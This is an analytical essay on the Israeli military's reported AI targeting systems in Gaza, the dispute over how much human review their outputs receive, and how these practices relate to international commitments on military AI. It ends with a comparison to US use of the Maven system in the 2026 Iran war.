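In 2019 the IDF created a targets division with hundreds of staff to produce targets faster with the help of AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the division's "machine" had generated 100 new targets a day during the eleven-day Gaza operation of May 2021, according to *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine. Kochavi said the army had sometimes found only 50 targets a year in Gaza in the past. Mimran and Dahan's *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* names a system used in that operation, the Gospel, but credits it with only 200 targets. Kochavi's higher figure may be for the whole division.

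The Israeli army apparently began using software to identify people during the same operation or soon after. In February 2023, the month of the summit, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the army had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch, which analysed the presentation in 2024, believes the tool was either the system now known as Lavender or one built on the same technology.

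Two weeks after the summit, Tal Mimran and Lior Weinstein published *The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield* (2023) on the site of the Lieber Institute, a military law institute at West Point. They noted that several senior officers had told the press "in recent weeks" about the IDF's AI tools. They thought the publicity might deter Israel's enemies, but warned that it would also justify others in using AI against Israel. They did not mention the summit. Since the IDF was publicizing its AI tools in February 2023, Israel was probably not avoiding the Call to Action to keep their existence secret, although it may still have wanted to keep outsiders from examining them.

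### How the targeting systems reportedly work

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, produces lists of buildings and other structures to attack, including the homes of suspected militants. +972 Magazine based its November 2023 account on seven unnamed current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One said that a person looks over the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them." The IDF has acknowledged the system, which its spokesperson said helps "to produce targets at a fast pace". The NZ Herald reported that the army used the Gospel to generate hundreds more targets after its existing bank ran low. By its count, the IDF struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, a daily rate about three times that of 2021.

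Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to Meyer's (2024) Fortune article, *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*. Human Rights Watch thinks that the software uses positive unlabelled learning. The developers start with data on people whom the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group, and add data on the rest of the population, whose status is unknown. The algorithm looks for traits that the suspects share and then rates everyone else by how closely they match. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, suggests that such traits might include sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person becomes a potential target, so they can lengthen the list just by lowering the threshold.

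The third system, Where's Daddy?, uses the location of mobile phones to alert operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool that does this, but did not confirm how it works. The organization warned that phone location is an unreliable way to track a person, because people in a war zone often change phones or numbers.

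The best-known figures come from a second investigation, published in April 2024, in which six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up article in *+972 Magazine*, reported that officers spent about 20 seconds approving each strike, often just checking that the target was a man, although they knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants even by the system's own criteria. An extract in *Lavender the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (Longreads, 2024) adds that officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind a rating, and that one source called the human check a "rubber stamp".

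Meyer wrote that Fortune could not verify these accounts. Six insiders' accounts are a substantial basis for a story, but nobody outside the Israeli military has been able to inspect Lavender or check its error rate.

### The IDF's reply and the dispute over human review

The IDF replied in April 2024 that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people the army may attack. Under its rules, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against its military advantage. The IDF also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

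The reply describes what the rules require, while the anonymous officers described what they did, so both accounts could be partly true. Elliott pointed out in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second checks. Its denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is harder to believe, because the Unit 8200 officer had described software that rates people on their likely links to militant groups.

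Mimran and Dahan argue that the 20-second check comes early in a longer process. After an intelligence officer suggests a target, it goes to a "target room", where lawyers, engineers and more senior officers review it and sometimes reject it. If every target went through this review, the short first check would matter much less. Mimran and Dahan concede that people under pressure tend to trust a computer's recommendations too readily, and want the second review to be compulsory "without exceptions".

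Elliott, a war crimes researcher, doubted that the army had enough lawyers to review its targets. The Israeli air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimated that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at a time. By those figures, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target, which is far more than 20 seconds but still very little time to study a strike on a crowded city. In a comment on Elliott's article, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target, especially in a large war. Cox was defending the IDF, but his objection also implies that lawyers in the target room may not have reviewed every strike.

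*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reached a harsher conclusion. Sylvia thought that AI could in principle make targeting more accurate, but that the IDF had used it to find more targets and strike them faster. Sylvia's main evidence was the number of strikes, which made careful review of each one unlikely. Sylvia acknowledged that outsiders could not confirm the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch also could not document when and where the IDF used each tool, but warned that relying on faulty data and rough approximations could lead the IDF to break the laws of war.

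### What commentators say about Israel's refusal

Ynetnews connected the two subjects before the war. Its *IDF uses AI in airstrikes, report*, apparently from mid-2023, summarises a Bloomberg report on the IDF's AI tools and adds that Israel was among "only a few countries, including Russia" to refuse an international agreement regulating military AI. The article does not name the agreement, but it is most likely the Call to Action. If so, the description is misleading, because many other states had not endorsed the Call either and it does not regulate military AI.

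Legal scholars Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin, who worked on opposite sides of the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations in 2013, discussed Israel's position in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (January 2024). They noted that Israel had endorsed neither the Call to Action nor the Political Declaration, and called its resistance to global limits "concerning given its extensive use of such technologies in the Gaza war."

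They explained why the refusal worried them but did not explain why Israel had refused. They cited no Israeli official or document on the decision, and cautioned that "very little is publicly known" about the country's military AI. They mainly called for more transparency, because outsiders cannot judge whether an army's intelligence methods are reasonable without a public record. They also criticised the United States for promoting the Declaration while saying little about the intelligence it gave Israel for targeting.

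In April 2024, Meyer made a similar point about the Political Declaration, listing Israel among the countries that had not signed it. He added that signing would not have forced Israel to change anything. Israel has since endorsed the Declaration, so both articles are out of date on this point.

These commentators show why Israel's refusal seemed more important after October 2023, but they provide no direct evidence of why Israel refused. Its reasons may still have been connected to AI targeting. The Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems, which REAIM covered but which are not the focus of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. A government that already relied on such software might therefore have been warier of REAIM than of the Geneva talks.

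Israel apparently endorsed the Political Declaration during the war, after the reports on Lavender. This makes it less convincing that Israel stayed out of the Call to Action to protect its targeting systems from criticism, since the reports should have made it even more reluctant to endorse the Declaration. Mimran and Dahan, who largely defended the IDF's procedures, also saw no conflict between those procedures and international norms. They wrote that REAIM and the Declaration "should lead the way ahead", but did not mention that Israel had declined to endorse the Call to Action.

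### The Council of Europe treaty

Critics also objected when Israel did sign an international AI agreement, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, in September 2024. An opinion piece in Mondoweiss, *Israel is joining the first global AI convention, here’s why that’s dangerous*, accused Israel of "glaring hypocrisy" for helping to draft rules on responsible AI while using Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza. Jewish Voice for Peace, an American group that opposes Israel's treatment of Palestinians, also called the signature hypocritical, according to Common Dreams.

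The convention does not cover national defence, so Israel's signature created no obligation about how the IDF chooses targets. Mondoweiss did not mention this exclusion. *Licence to abuse?* (2024), from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World, did discuss the convention's national security exemptions and argued that they could make Israel's conduct worse.

Israel's signature on the convention is, by itself, weak evidence of its attitude to military AI, even though a government that wants to keep foreign rules away from its military might well prefer such a treaty to the Call to Action. The exclusion applies to every party, and Britain and the United States signed too.

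### Whether the reported practices would breach the Call to Action

If the anonymous officers' accounts are accurate, the practices they describe conflict most clearly with point 13 of the Call to Action, on personnel understanding the limits of their systems. Officers who approve a target without looking at the data behind it cannot know why the software selected that person. They knew that Lavender made mistakes, but they could not have identified the wrong names from an average error rate.

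The 20-second check also seems contrary to the purpose of point 12, on human oversight. But because the text doesn't define oversight, the IDF could answer that a second review followed. Human Rights Watch's complaint about mass surveillance in Gaza is relevant to point 10, on the lawful handling of data. Israel would presumably say its data collection was lawful.

It is harder to show a breach of point 6, under which humans remain responsible and accountable. Yuval Abraham, the journalist who broke the Lavender story, told Democracy Now! that "AI-based warfare allows people to escape accountability." Yet several experts interviewed by +972 Magazine stressed that people had chosen how to use the software and how many civilian deaths to accept. Commanders who make those choices remain responsible for them, and point 6 would be meaningless only if nobody ever held them to account.

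On the IDF's account, there would be no breach of the Call to Action. Because the document creates no body to decide between the two accounts and adds no legal duties, endorsing it would probably have changed little in Gaza. At most, it might have given Israel's allies another promise to cite when pressing Israel to be more careful. Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, thought that only such pressure had made the IDF change its procedures.

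### The comparison with the United States in Iran

The United States endorsed the Call to Action and wrote the Political Declaration, and it has since used AI to choose targets on a large scale. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports, based on statements by senior officials, that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help select weapons after the United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, which incorporates Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*.

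On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Klare gives the death toll as more than 170, mostly pupils, while a UN mission counted 157. American officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the school's site had changed, but the military had not properly updated its records.

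How much Maven contributed is still unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believed a person had made the final decision. If he is right, the strike would have met a bare requirement for human approval, but that approval did not save anyone in the school. The US military later tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

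Israel fought in the same war. A senior Israeli military official said that its strikes in Iran and Lebanon would have been impossible on that scale without automated tools to coordinate them, according to Ynetnews' *Shaping the new battlefield*. Israel and its ally both relied heavily on AI to plan their attacks, although only its ally had endorsed the Call to Action. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) faults the REAIM documents and the Political Declaration for discussing "responsibility" too abstractly to show armies what the law requires.

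The comparison is imperfect, because the Biden administration endorsed the Call to Action and the Trump administration fought the war. But the American military was already developing Maven when the United States endorsed the text in 2023, and evidently saw no conflict between the two. Israel could have made the same judgment about the Gospel and Lavender. Its officials may have expected critics to cite such a promise against Israel more often than against the United States, but no published evidence shows that this influenced the decision.
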